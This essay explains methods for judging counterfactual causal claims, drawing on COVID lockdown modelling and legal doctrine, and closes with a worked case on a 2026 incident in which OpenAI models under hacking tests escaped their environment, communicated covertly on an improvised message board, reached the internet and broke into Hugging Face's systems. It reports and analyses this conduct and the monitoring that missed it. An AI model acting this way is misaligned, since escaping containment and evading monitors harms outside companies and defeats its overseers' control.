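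Wood and Wit rebuilt a 2020 version of the model and let the line bend wherever the data supported it. They also corrected some durations, such as increasing the average time from first symptoms to hospital from 4 days to 6.5. In the rebuilt model, each infected person was probably infecting fewer than one other person some days before the lockdown began, so infections were already falling. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, which works backward from deaths to the infections that led to them, also suggests that infections began falling before the lockdown. Wood and Wit conclude that the lockdown probably didn't start the decline, though they don't claim it had no effect. They see no sound basis for using the Imperial model to estimate deaths under different lockdown dates.

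They also question the comparison between the two simulated histories. Imperial's fitting method simulates many epidemics in parallel and repeatedly selects those closest to the data. The alternative epidemic can't be corrected this way because it never happened and so has no data. If the model is wrong, some of the gap between the two histories could be model error. Ferguson says that modelling the past usually involves less uncertainty than modelling the future, but this advantage largely disappears once the imagined history departs from the recorded one.

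If infections were falling before 23 March, the mandatory lockdown deserves less credit. Even so, far fewer people would have caught the virus if growth had stopped a week earlier. Whether the government could have made that happen depends on why people changed their behaviour. If they were following the advice of 16 March, the same advice on 9 March might have worked about as well. If they were reacting to alarming news, they might have changed their behaviour at the same time regardless of what the government advised. Ferguson acknowledges that models usually treat behaviour as constant except when governments intervene, because nobody can predict well how it will change. He also accepts that we will never know whether a more voluntary approach would have been enough in Britain.

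*Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports an analysis by two other critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They argue that the model's assumptions can't be tested and that a scenario is not a prediction. They also say, mistakenly, that the modelling wasn't a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal. Knock and colleagues had published it in *Science Translational Medicine*. But peer review couldn't have supplied the missing evidence about why people stayed at home.

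A simulation of this kind needs a well-understood process and plenty of data on how it unfolded. An investigator might have both for malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another. The equations for a decision by a chief executive or a minister would mostly be guesses.

### Comparing with places that chose differently

The economist David Paton, writing in UnHerd (2025), uses evidence from other countries to dispute the Inquiry's figure. He cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average, and a study that found no lower excess deaths in countries that acted earlier. Both findings concern the interventional question of what lockdowns do in general. A small average effect is compatible with a large one in England, where the epidemic was doubling every few days, but it is evidence against any model that would predict large effects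 almost everywhere.

Paton also cites Sweden, which had no lockdown and one of the lowest excess death rates in western Europe. Ferguson compares Sweden with its neighbour Denmark, which had mandatory measures. Swedes reduced their contact almost as much as Danes did, but Sweden took longer to stop the epidemic growing. In Brazil, which also had no national lockdown, the epidemic kept growing until the autumn. Advocates can therefore support either side by choosing which country to use as a comparison.

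The choice of comparison can change the size of an estimate as well as its direction. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) discusses an estimate that the 2008 financial crisis and the British response to it cost about a year of life per person. That estimate assumes that life expectancy would otherwise have kept rising at its earlier rate. Wood and colleagues instead used the least deprived tenth of the population to represent what would have happened without the crisis, and measured how far everyone else fell behind. This method, called difference in differences, gave a loss of seven to nine weeks. That figure is too low if the crisis also shortened the lives of the least deprived.

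Synthetic control makes the choice less arbitrary by blending several comparison cases. The analyst assigns the cases weights that add up to 1, chosen so that the blend matches the case of interest as closely as possible before the policy. Any gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect. Economists have used the method to compare smoking in California after a tobacco-control law with smoking in a blend of other American states.

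In this invented example, a country introduces compulsory safety audits for AI companies at the start of 2025. The figures are serious incidents per year.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (no audits) | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Country B (no audits) | 16 | 18 | 20 | 26 |
| Blend: ¾ of A plus ¼ of B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| Country with audits from 2025 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

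The blend matches the country exactly until the audits begin. After that, the blend has 17 incidents and the country has 13, so the estimated effect is four fewer incidents. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the analyst can pretend that each of the other countries introduced audits in 2025 and see how often a gap this large appears without the policy. A real study would need many more countries and years.

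The method assumes that nothing else happened in 2025 to reduce incidents in the country with audits, and that the audits didn't affect the other countries. If careless companies moved from the audited country to country B, they would raise the blend's total and make the audits look more effective than they were. A pause by only some labs could create the same problem if rivals rushed to overtake them and had more accidents as a result. An analyst who used those rivals as the comparison group would overestimate how much the pause had helped.

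A worldwide pause would leave no comparison group. The analyst could only compare the labs with their own past and assume that earlier trends would have continued, as in the one-year estimate for the financial crisis. Policies that apply to only some countries, such as controls on chip exports, allow comparisons between countries. Catastrophes are also hard to study this way because they are so rare. If no country has ever had one, all countries have the same record, so the analyst learns nothing from a match between them.

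Even a perfect synthetic control estimates a total, so, like a trial, it can't show whether audits would have prevented a particular incident.

### Clues from inside the case

An investigator can also look for traces of the process that led to the outcome. *Qualitative Inference from Causal Models* (Humphreys and Jacobs, 2017) defines process tracing as a way to infer causal effects within a single case from the observable implications of causal processes. The investigator works out what the records should contain if each explanation were true, then checks them.

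Political scientists distinguish two useful kinds of test. Failing a *hoop test* rules an explanation out, but passing doesn't prove it. For example, a pause could have given engineers time to find the flaw behind an accident only if the tools available at the time could detect that flaw. Finding a *smoking gun* strongly supports an explanation, but not finding one weakens it only slightly. An example is a message written before the accident in which an engineer reports finding the flaw and asks for two more weeks to fix it. Few such messages would exist if a pause would have been useless, but many engineers who needed two more weeks would never have written one.

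Bayes's theorem covers both hoop tests and smoking guns. According to *Bayesian Answers*, a chapter of Humphreys and Jacobs's book *Integrated Inferences*, our conclusion should depend on how consistent the evidence is with the explanation, how unique it is to that explanation, and what we already knew. Failing a hoop test damages an explanation because the failure is inconsistent with it. A smoking gun is convincing because we would rarely find one if a different explanation were true.

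In model A, a pause would have prevented 10 of every 30 disasters (the saved incidents) but not the other 20 (the doomed ones), so PN starts at 1/3. Suppose a pause can help only by giving engineers time to run a long test. The test must then be able to detect the flaw in all 10 saved incidents. Suppose it could also detect the flaw in 5 of the 20 doomed incidents, but the repair would have come too late.

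Suppose investigators run the test on a copy of the system after a disaster. If the test detects the flaw, the incident is one of 15, of which a pause would have prevented 10, so the probability of necessity (PN) rises from 1/3 to 2/3. If the test misses the flaw, PN falls to zero. The size of the rise depends on the assumption that the test can detect the flaw in only 5 of the 20 incidents that a pause would not have prevented. If it could detect the flaw in all 20, a positive result would leave PN at 1/3.

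Humphreys and Jacobs derive such figures from a causal model instead of from the investigator's impressions. The investigator writes down which factors can affect which, and how likely each response type is. The model then determines how much each clue should change the answer, and which clues are irrelevant. For example, once the investigator knows that the labs carried on, evidence that a chief executive was in a hurry doesn't help in judging whether the test would have worked, unless the hurry also affected how engineers built the system.

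In an example from Humphreys's online guide *Process tracing*, the probability that one event caused another starts at 12.8%. Finding that an intermediate step never happened reduces it to zero, but finding that the step did happen increases it only to 15%. A different clue reduces it to 8.8% if present and increases it to 23.1% if absent. According to the guide, these results depend on a model that the method makes explicit but doesn't justify. Researchers can improve the model by first updating it with data from many other cases.

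Humphreys's slides in *The Use of Clues* describe a similar imbalance more generally. Confirming the steps between a cause and an outcome is usually of limited value, especially when there are many, while finding that a step is missing can be decisive. A detailed account of an accident can therefore be weaker evidence than it seems. Investigators may document every step from the labs' decision to the disaster and still not know whether the disaster would have happened some other way if the labs had paused.

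Unlike historians, people investigating an AI incident can sometimes rerun part of the case. If a lab has kept the model and its logs, engineers can repair the flaw in a copy and repeat the attack. If the attack now fails, they have good evidence that the repair would have stopped the original attack. They still have to judge whether a pause would have led to the repair, and whether the attacker would have tried something else.

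IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide for evaluators, says the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but can't estimate an intervention's net effect. Investigators might show that a pause would have prevented one accident and still not know whether pauses prevent more accidents than they cause.

### Expert judgment, before and after

Investigators can ask experts about the parts of an alternative history that leave no trace, such as how a rival would have reacted to a pause that never happened. In a structured elicitation, the organiser defines the question precisely, and each expert gives a probability in private. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers. Some organisers also ask questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. This assumes that experts who do well on the test questions are also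 good at judging imagined histories, which nobody can check directly.

For PN, the most useful question to ask the experts is how often a pause would backfire. In the pause example, if they agree that this happens in at most 5% of incidents, the upper bound on PN drops from 1 to 1/2, though the new bound is only as reliable as their estimate.

Experts who know about a disaster may also exaggerate how foreseeable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. An organiser can try to find experts who haven't heard how the case ended and show them only what people knew before the decision, but there may be no such experts for a famous accident.

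Forecasts recorded before the event avoid this problem. Suppose that forecasters had put the risk of disaster at 30% if the labs carried on and 20% if they paused. The disaster can't have influenced either figure. But we can never score the 20% forecast, because the labs didn't pause. Our confidence in it has to come from how well the same forecasters did on other conditional questions whose conditions came true. We also need to know whether their 20% was for a pause imposed from outside or for one that labs chose after finding something alarming.

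The Imperial team's pandemic work shows how hard it can be to tell whether a condition was met. Critics say that one of its early reports predicted 42,000 deaths in Sweden without a lockdown, and that Sweden proved the prediction wrong. Ferguson replies that the report compared *suppression*, meaning reducing contact enough to make infections fall, with weaker *mitigation*. He says it never mentioned lockdowns, and that Sweden achieved suppression by largely voluntary means. This describes the forecast fairly but makes it hard to test. Suppression is defined by its result, so a country where infections soon fell can't count as a case of mitigation. A forecast about a specific policy, such as closing schools and restaurants by a certain date, would have been easier to test.

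Later events can also make a recorded forecast out of date. In July 2020, the team modelled a winter with uncontrolled transmission from December and projected more than 64,000 hospital deaths between September and the end of March. England locked down again in January, yet the UK had 85,000 Covid deaths over those months. Ferguson attributes part of the excess to the Alpha variant, which spread more easily and was more severe. Anyone using the July projection to estimate what would have happened without the January lockdown has to decide how to account for Alpha.

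Recorded forecasts are therefore better evidence of the risks as they appeared at the time than of how a particular case would have ended. An investigator can start from the probabilities in these forecasts and update them with clues from the case, as in the long test example.

### Matching the method to the claim

| Type of claim | Method | What it needs | How it most often fails |
|---|---|---|---|
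| "The harm would have been about half as large" | Simulation | A well-understood process and detailed data on how it unfolded | People's behaviour changes for reasons outside the model |
| "This country's policy reduced its incidents" | Synthetic control | Similar places without the policy, and unaffected by it | The policy was worldwide, or rivals reacted to it |
| "This safeguard would have stopped this accident" | Process tracing | Good records, and clues that the rival explanations wouldn't also produce | Investigators confirm each step but overlook another route to the same harm |
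| "A rival would probably have rushed ahead" | Expert elicitation | Experts with relevant knowledge and a precise question | The experts' judgment is affected by knowing the outcome |
| "A pause would have lowered the risk, as things stood then" | Recorded conditional forecasts | Clear conditions, and forecasters who have done well on similar questions | Nobody can tell whether the condition was met |

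## When several labs or failures would each have been enough

All of these methods test whether changing one decision would change the outcome. This can mislead when several decisions would each have been enough to cause the harm.

Suppose three labs each release an AI system with the same flaw. One morning all three systems flood a payment network with transactions, and the traffic from any one of them would have been enough to crash it. If any one lab had paused, the other two systems would still have crashed the network, but there would have been no crash if all three had paused.

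Under the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Applied to one lab at a time, the test implies that none of the three labs caused the crash, because it would still have happened if only one lab had paused. It would not have happened if all three had paused. The probability of necessity is therefore 0 for each lab's decision and 1 for the three decisions together. These figures are consistent, and "had the labs paused, there would have been no crash" is true if it means all three labs. The three zeros do not show that nobody caused the crash.

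This is a case of overdetermination. In preemption, a related case, one lab causes the harm before another can. Suppose the first lab's system crashes the network in March, and engineers then repair the network. In June a second lab launches an equally flawed system, which does no damage because of the repair. If the first lab had paused, the June system would have crashed the unrepaired network. If either lab alone had paused, there would still have been one crash that year, so the but-for test treats the two labs alike, although only the first lab's system did any damage. Dyrkolbotn (2017) notes in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that the exact meaning of both terms remains elusive. The useful question for an investigator is whether the second system played any part in the harm.

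### The NESS test

Lawyers know the problem from cases in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The legal scholar Richard Wright argues that the but-for test is good at identifying causes but can't be relied on to rule them out. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, defends a replacement that he developed from the work of Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré. It asks whether something was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), and has three steps:

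1. List the conditions that actually existed before the harm.
2. Choose a set of them that was sufficient for the harm.
3. Remove the suspected cause from the set. If the remaining conditions are no longer sufficient, it was a cause.

Traffic from the first lab's system and the network's limited capacity were together enough for a crash, even without traffic from the other two labs. The limited capacity alone was not enough. The first lab's release was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning, so were the other two releases.

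The June system fails the test because any sufficient set containing it would also have to contain a network still unrepaired in June, and no such network existed. Wright treats a fire that arrives late the same way, since it can burn down a house only if the house is still standing.

The NESS test also covers harms to which many people contribute a little. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904, 26 mills discharged sewage into a creek and the stench made the plaintiff's land useless. No mill's discharge was enough alone, and presumably the land would still have stunk if any one mill had stopped. The court still held that all the mills had caused the injury. Wright agrees, since each discharge was necessary to some set of discharges that was only just large enough to cause it.

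Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, objects in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient". In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that this adds nothing, because someone who has drunk the poison ends up dead whether or not she was alive at that moment.

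The philosopher Sander Beckers answers this objection in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) by defining sufficiency with structural equations. A set of conditions is sufficient for a result if the result's equation produces it whatever values the other variables take. A chain of these sufficient conditions must connect a cause to the harm. Claire's chain is broken if the model includes a variable for the poison taking effect, because the poison never took effect.

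### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but apply it in altered circumstances. For the first of the three labs, the 2005 version of their definition works like this:

1. Check that the lab released its system and that the crash happened.
2. Suppose that the other two labs had paused.
3. Apply the but-for test in that situation. With the first lab's release there is a crash, and without it there is none.
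4. Restore other facts to what they actually were, in any combination, while keeping the release. The crash must still follow.
5. Remove anything irrelevant from the proposed cause, so that "releasing the system and sneezing" doesn't count.

The first lab passes the test, and so do the others. The fourth step rules out the June system. If the March lab had paused, the June release would have determined whether the network crashed. But the June system never actually brought the network down, and if we hold that fact fixed in the scenario where the March lab pauses, the crash no longer happens.

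*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later made the definition stricter. Investigators may hold facts fixed only at their actual values, so they may not suppose that the other labs acted differently. The March lab still counts as a cause, because if we hold fixed that the June system never brought the network down, there would have been no crash without the March release. But holding facts fixed doesn't make any one of the three simultaneous releases a cause, because the other two really happened. Only the three releases together are a cause, and each one is "part of a cause".

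Halpern sees an advantage in this, because the stricter definition distinguishes the three-lab case from one in which the network would have crashed only under the traffic from all three systems, where each release is a cause by itself. But the result depends on how detailed the model is. If the model specifies which combination of systems overloaded the network, each of the three simultaneous releases becomes a cause under the stricter definition too. An inquiry therefore shouldn't attach much importance to whether a lab was "a cause" or "part of a cause". The NESS and Halpern–Pearl approaches are also closer than they look, since Beckers shows in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) that Halpern's stricter definition is one way of making the NESS idea precise.

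Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which options the causal model includes. In an example of Wright's that Halpern discusses, one factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. If the first factory could only discharge everything or nothing, the second didn't contribute to the injury. If the first could have discharged 4 units, the second factory's 13 would then have determined whether the injury occurred, so the second factory counts as a cause. For AI labs, an investigator would need to know whether a lab could have released its system to fewer users or could only have cancelled the release.

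### One third each

Both tests give a yes-or-no answer. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things we would have to change to make the act decisive. Two other labs would have had to pause before the first lab's decision made a difference, so k is 2 and each lab's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If the network would have crashed only under all three systems, each lab's decision would already be decisive, and its degree of responsibility would be 1.

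The June lab scores 0 because it was not a cause. The March lab scores 1 if we may hold fixed that the June system never brought the network down. That requires imagining that an unrepaired network survived the June system's traffic. If we consider this too unrealistic, we have to suppose that the June lab also paused, and the March lab's score falls to 1/2.

These scores are not shares of a total. The three labs' scores happen to add up to 1, but they would add up to 3 if the crash had needed all three systems, and to 1.5 if it had needed at least two. In an election won 11–0, each voter scores 1/6, because five others would have had to switch sides before that voter's vote mattered. A court therefore can't use the scores directly to divide damages.

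Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition". It counts the changes needed but ignores the size of each contribution, so a small lab can score as highly as a large one. He suggests alternatives, such as giving some contributors more weight, or halving the score for each change needed, which would give each of the three labs 1/4. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the original measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. It does not measure moral blame, though, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. They define a separate degree of blame, which also depends on what the agent believed.

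### "Someone else would have done it"

A lab may defend itself by saying that if it had paused, someone else would have caused the same harm. As a claim about outcomes, this is sound if another lab would have caused harm of the same kind and size within the period in question, despite any effect the pause had on that other lab.

Suppose the March lab argues that the June system would have crashed the network anyway. If there was a 90% chance of this and nothing else changed, a pause in March would have had only a 10% chance of preventing a crash that year. But the pause would also have given engineers three more months to find and repair the weakness. If they had a one-in-three chance of doing so by June, the chance of a June crash would have fallen to 90% × 2/3 = 60%, and the chance that a pause would have prevented a crash that year would have risen to 40%. Even if the network would have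 crashed in June anyway, the March lab still brought the crash forward by three months.

Even if the outcome would have been the same without the lab, the lab may still have been a cause. Beckers discusses a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died either way, but the trainee's shot killed him, and it counts as a cause under the NESS test. Under an earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens, it didn't, because the trainee's failure to shoot would also have led to the victim's death. Beckers's revised definition takes into account how each would lead to the death. The shot killed the victim directly, whereas not shooting would have killed him through the supervisor, so the trainee made a difference to how the victim died.

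All three labs in the overdetermined crash could truthfully use the defence. Accepting it from each of them would excuse them all for a harm they could have prevented together. A more useful question is whether a lab could have offered to pause if the others did too. A lab that made this offer and was refused has a better excuse than one that never tried.

A lab might also argue that whoever replaced it would have done worse. If that is true, carrying on reduced the expected harm, which could justify the decision. But the lab needs evidence both that its rival would have gone ahead and that the rival was more dangerous.

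Critics of the defence reply that the first lab to launch speeds up the race. A successful launch attracts investors and engineers and pushes rivals to release something better. The supervisor in Beckers's example acts only if the trainee doesn't, but a rival lab may act because the leader did. Suppose the June lab was responding to the March launch and would otherwise have waited until the following February. A pause in March would then have prevented any crash that year, so the March lab caused the crash even under the but-for test.

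It is hard to establish how much one lab speeds up the others. If many companies are already competing, one more may add little pressure. Releasing one product three months early doesn't necessarily bring every later system forward by three months, and it might also alert regulators sooner. The best evidence for the defence would be documents from before the first launch, such as a rival's budget or release schedule, showing what the rival had already planned.

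### How courts deal with several causes

Under American law's explicit rule for simultaneous causes, if each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the law, adopted this rule in section 27 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022). Sebok, in *Damages*, explains that when two wrongful acts cause harm simultaneously, both wrongdoers are liable for all or part of the damages. The three labs therefore could not escape liability by blaming one another if their releases were wrongful. The rule wouldn't make the June lab liable, because its system did no damage.

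Courts face a different problem when only one defendant caused the harm but nobody knows which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired towards the plaintiff and a shot hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove who had fired it, so the Supreme Court of California held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his.

The Supreme Court of California extended this idea in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't identify the one that had supplied her mother. The court refused to apply its *Summers* rule unchanged, because the five companies in the appeal might all be innocent. It rejected her argument that the companies had acted together, because copying one another's tests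 and marketing was common industry practice. It also refused to hold each company liable for following an industry-wide standard, partly because the government had helped set the standards.

The court instead created market-share liability, by four votes to three. If a plaintiff sues companies that together made a substantial share of the drug, each must pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proves that it couldn't have made the dose in question. Over 1,000 similar cases, a company with 30% of the market would pay the equivalent of 300 full awards, roughly one for each injury its own pills caused. The dissenting judges objected that a company could have to pay for an injury it had very probably played no part in.

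Market-share liability wouldn't help with the three-lab crash, because investigators know that all three systems hit the network. It would better suit a case in which an attacker used one of several AI models and nobody could tell which. With DES, a company's market share was a reasonable estimate of the chance that it had supplied a given dose, because every company used the same formula. But AI models differ in their safeguards, and attackers may avoid the best-protected ones, so dividing damages by number of users could charge careful labs too much.

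### Several safeguards in one organisation

Suppose an AI company has a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a reviewer who checks new customers' conversations, and a system that suspends suspicious accounts. A user gets past all three and causes harm that any one of them would have prevented if it had worked. This harm required all three safeguards to fail, whereas in the three-lab case any one lab's release was enough to cause the crash. Each failure therefore passes the but-for test and has a degree of responsibility of 1. The filter team may be right that the reviewer should have caught the user, but that only makes the reviewer's failure another cause.

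The answer changes if the safeguards depend on each other. Suppose the filter only raises an alarm that the reviewer has to act on. The filter misses the request, and the reviewer is off duty. Correcting either failure alone would not have prevented the harm, so the harm is overdetermined and each failure scores 1/2. The quiet warning had the same structure, because the labs and the government both had to act to prevent the disaster. Investigators need to establish whether any one safeguard could have prevented the harm or all of them had to work before they decide which failures mattered.

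They should also look for an earlier decision that affected several safeguards. If a manager cut the budget for both the filter and the reviewer, that decision may pass the but-for test even though neither failure does. A regulator that could have stopped all three labs might have prevented the crash even though no single lab could have.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If a company has three safeguards and each would stop an attack on its own, each scores 1/3 for the safe outcome, and any two could fail without harm. If one stops working, the other two score 1/2 each. If two stop working, the last scores 1, and the company depends on it entirely. A company can calculate these scores before anything goes wrong, but they don't show how likely the safeguards are to fail together, and three safeguards that the same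 trick defeats may offer little more protection than one.

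## Worked case: would stopping the tests have prevented the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into internal systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May and had several chances to stop the work. Anyone who says that stopping the tests would have prevented the breach needs to specify when they would have been stopped, because stopping in May would have changed different things than stopping in July.

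OpenAI gives the dates in a technical report that it published on 26 August:

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw disallowed internet access, and a model using an improvised message board | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a security test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
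| 4–6 July | The models' activity caused an outage | OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July and made repairs |
| 7 July | | Security tests resumed |
| 8 July | Models reached the internet again | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 10–13 July | Models found login details for Hugging Face accounts, then broke into its systems | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the breach | OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer |
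| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | OpenAI stopped the tests, and a day later linked its models to the breach |

### Which breach, and by when?

"The breach would not have happened" can mean, narrowly, that no OpenAI model would have broken into Hugging Face's internal systems by 31 July or, widely, that no OpenAI model under test would have broken into any outside company's systems by the end of 2026.

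The claim would be false if we widened it to all AI companies, whatever OpenAI had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an evaluation nonprofit, has documented 44 incidents in which developers' AI agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Some were much milder than breaking into a company, but the count makes the July breach look less unusual.

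OpenAI's models had also already used other people's accounts to put files on Hugging Face on 26 May, during unrelated work. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July breach, but the earlier incident suggests that models could reach the same target in more than one way.

The wide outcome is harder to judge because the breach changed OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and describes new isolation, monitoring and training measures, and a pause in some training. If a lucky decision had averted the July breach, OpenAI might have kept its old safeguards while its models became more capable, and a later breach could then have been worse.

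### The stop that OpenAI tried

OpenAI stopped its security tests for about two days in early July, so part of the alternative history actually happened. Engineers fixed the weaknesses they had found, and three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. The next day OpenAI approved restarting the tests.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied that week's records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), dates the first runs in its data to about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By OpenAI's timeline, models were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours later. The stop didn't prevent the breach, though it may have delayed it by a few days.

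The repairs addressed a weakness in OpenAI's systems but changed neither the models nor the tests. The model that did most of the damage had been in training while the forbidden internet access was available, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around restrictions. The 898 tasks still included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another were among those 198. After the restart, the model therefore had as much reason as before to look for a way out.

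This is good evidence that a short stop with a partial repair would not have prevented the breach, but it is weak evidence about a more thorough stop. On 20 July, once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked the test from running and initially cut off all outbound network access from the research environment. It did both within about a day. OpenAI could presumably have done the same on 5 July, somewhat disrupting other research, if the people in charge had thought it necessary.

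### What the people in charge knew

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. That is true in the sense that one of its teams knew. By 27 June, on-call staff also knew that models in a security test were using an improvised message board. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the 5 July response didn't know about the message board or how significant the communication between models was. It doesn't say whether those leaders knew about the internet access in May.

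We therefore have to choose between two alternative histories of the restart. In one, the leaders know only what they actually knew but are more cautious. In the other, somebody tells them what staff saw in May and June. The second is the more natural change to imagine, because it only requires one message to reach the right person. But that message might not have changed the decision. The on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June and still thought the test could continue. The leaders would have had more reason for alarm, since by 5 July there had also been an outage and they had evidence that models had gained administrator access. They would probably have looked harder at the models' behaviour, but it is less certain that they would have kept the tests closed.

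### Judging each chance

**Late May.** *If the team had reported the internet access to the incident leaders, and OpenAI had stopped the affected work until it had contained the models, there would have been no break-in at Hugging Face by 31 July.* This is probably true. The May incidents that OpenAI describes happened mostly in training, so "stopping the tests" is a misleading name for this intervention, and a stop then could have achieved more than a later one. OpenAI's review found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, became more common during training runs that contributed to the model. Engineers who intervened early could have closed the security gap and also stopped rewarding this behaviour.

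They might not have succeeded, because OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of ordinary training in teamwork, so it could have come back. If OpenAI had responded in May as it did in July, with a quick repair and a restart, we can't say what would have happened. Models would probably have found another way onto the internet, but six weeks is long enough that we can't assume they would have got into Hugging Face by the end of July.

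*If on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June, there would have been no break-in by 31 July.* This is probably false if they had done nothing else. The runs that broke into Hugging Face began after the restart on 7 July, so stopping a run in June wouldn't have prevented them. Staff could have made repairs before restarting, but judging by what happened in July, the models would probably have escaped again soon, and the breach might have happened earlier than it did.

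A stop would have been more useful if staff had also told the leaders about the message board. That would have required staff to judge the alert differently or to follow a rule instead of their own judgment. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for the most severe alerts from its new monitoring system. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so a similar rule would probably have stopped the test, though it wouldn't have determined what OpenAI did next.

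**5–7 July.** *Had OpenAI kept its security tests closed until August, there would have been no break-in by 31 July.* This is almost certainly true, because the runs that carried out the breach would not have happened. Some doubt remains because models in training had also reached the internet in May, and training could have continued. The claim doesn't cover what would have happened when the tests reopened in August.

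A more useful claim is that OpenAI would have avoided the July breach if it had resumed the tests only after cutting off every route to the internet it could find. This is probably true but not certain, because the models exploited several previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's search might have missed. For the same reason, closing the routes it found would have given only limited assurance against other breaches that year. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

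**8–13 July.** *Had OpenAI stopped the tests by the end of 10 July, there would have been no break-in by 31 July.* This too is almost certainly true. Models had found usable Hugging Face logins on the morning of 10 July, but they first extracted secrets from its internal systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues report some unplanned evidence that a stop would have worked. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the runs ended at once, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. Hugging Face didn't lock out the remaining agents until 13 July. A stop on the afternoon of 11 July would have limited the damage but come too late to prevent a breach.

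Nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop, so stopping the tests would have required better monitoring. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is credible, but an alert doesn't guarantee a stop, as 27 June showed. OpenAI also improved its monitors for the investigation using hindsight about this incident, so those versions couldn't have existed in early July. A fairer comparison is with the monitors it already had, which covered much of its other work but not these tests. OpenAI reports that its monitors flagged the activity very effectively in retrospect, but it doesn't give separate results for the older versions. Extending the older monitors to the tests would probably have prevented the breach, provided that somebody acted on the alert.

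OpenAI also found that models became over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when they ran with the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product. The chance of the breach would not necessarily have fallen as much, because about 700 agents (separate copies of the models) took part in the attack. A hundredth of 700 is seven, and one success might have been enough because the agents shared their discoveries.

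**16 July.** *If OpenAI had acted on the day Hugging Face announced the breach, instead of three days later, it would have prevented the breach.* This is false because the intrusion had ended by 13 July. Earlier action could still have reduced the harm to OpenAI, whose systems the models were attacking until 19 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticises the company for taking about a week to discover what its models had done. That is a fair criticism of its monitoring, but detecting the breach after it had ended could not have prevented it.

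### An earlier response is not prevention

OpenAI's technical report says that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's article quotes this accurately, but its headline attributes to OpenAI the claim that the signals could have *prevented* the breach. That would have required someone to respond to the signals, the response to address the real problem, and the fix to last. OpenAI did respond on 5 July, and the breach followed within a week.

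The headline may be true, since "could have prevented" requires only that some response would have stopped the breach, and a thorough one in May probably would have, but OpenAI didn't say this. Axios is more careful, writing that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" warning signs, which describes the decisions without saying what better ones would have achieved.

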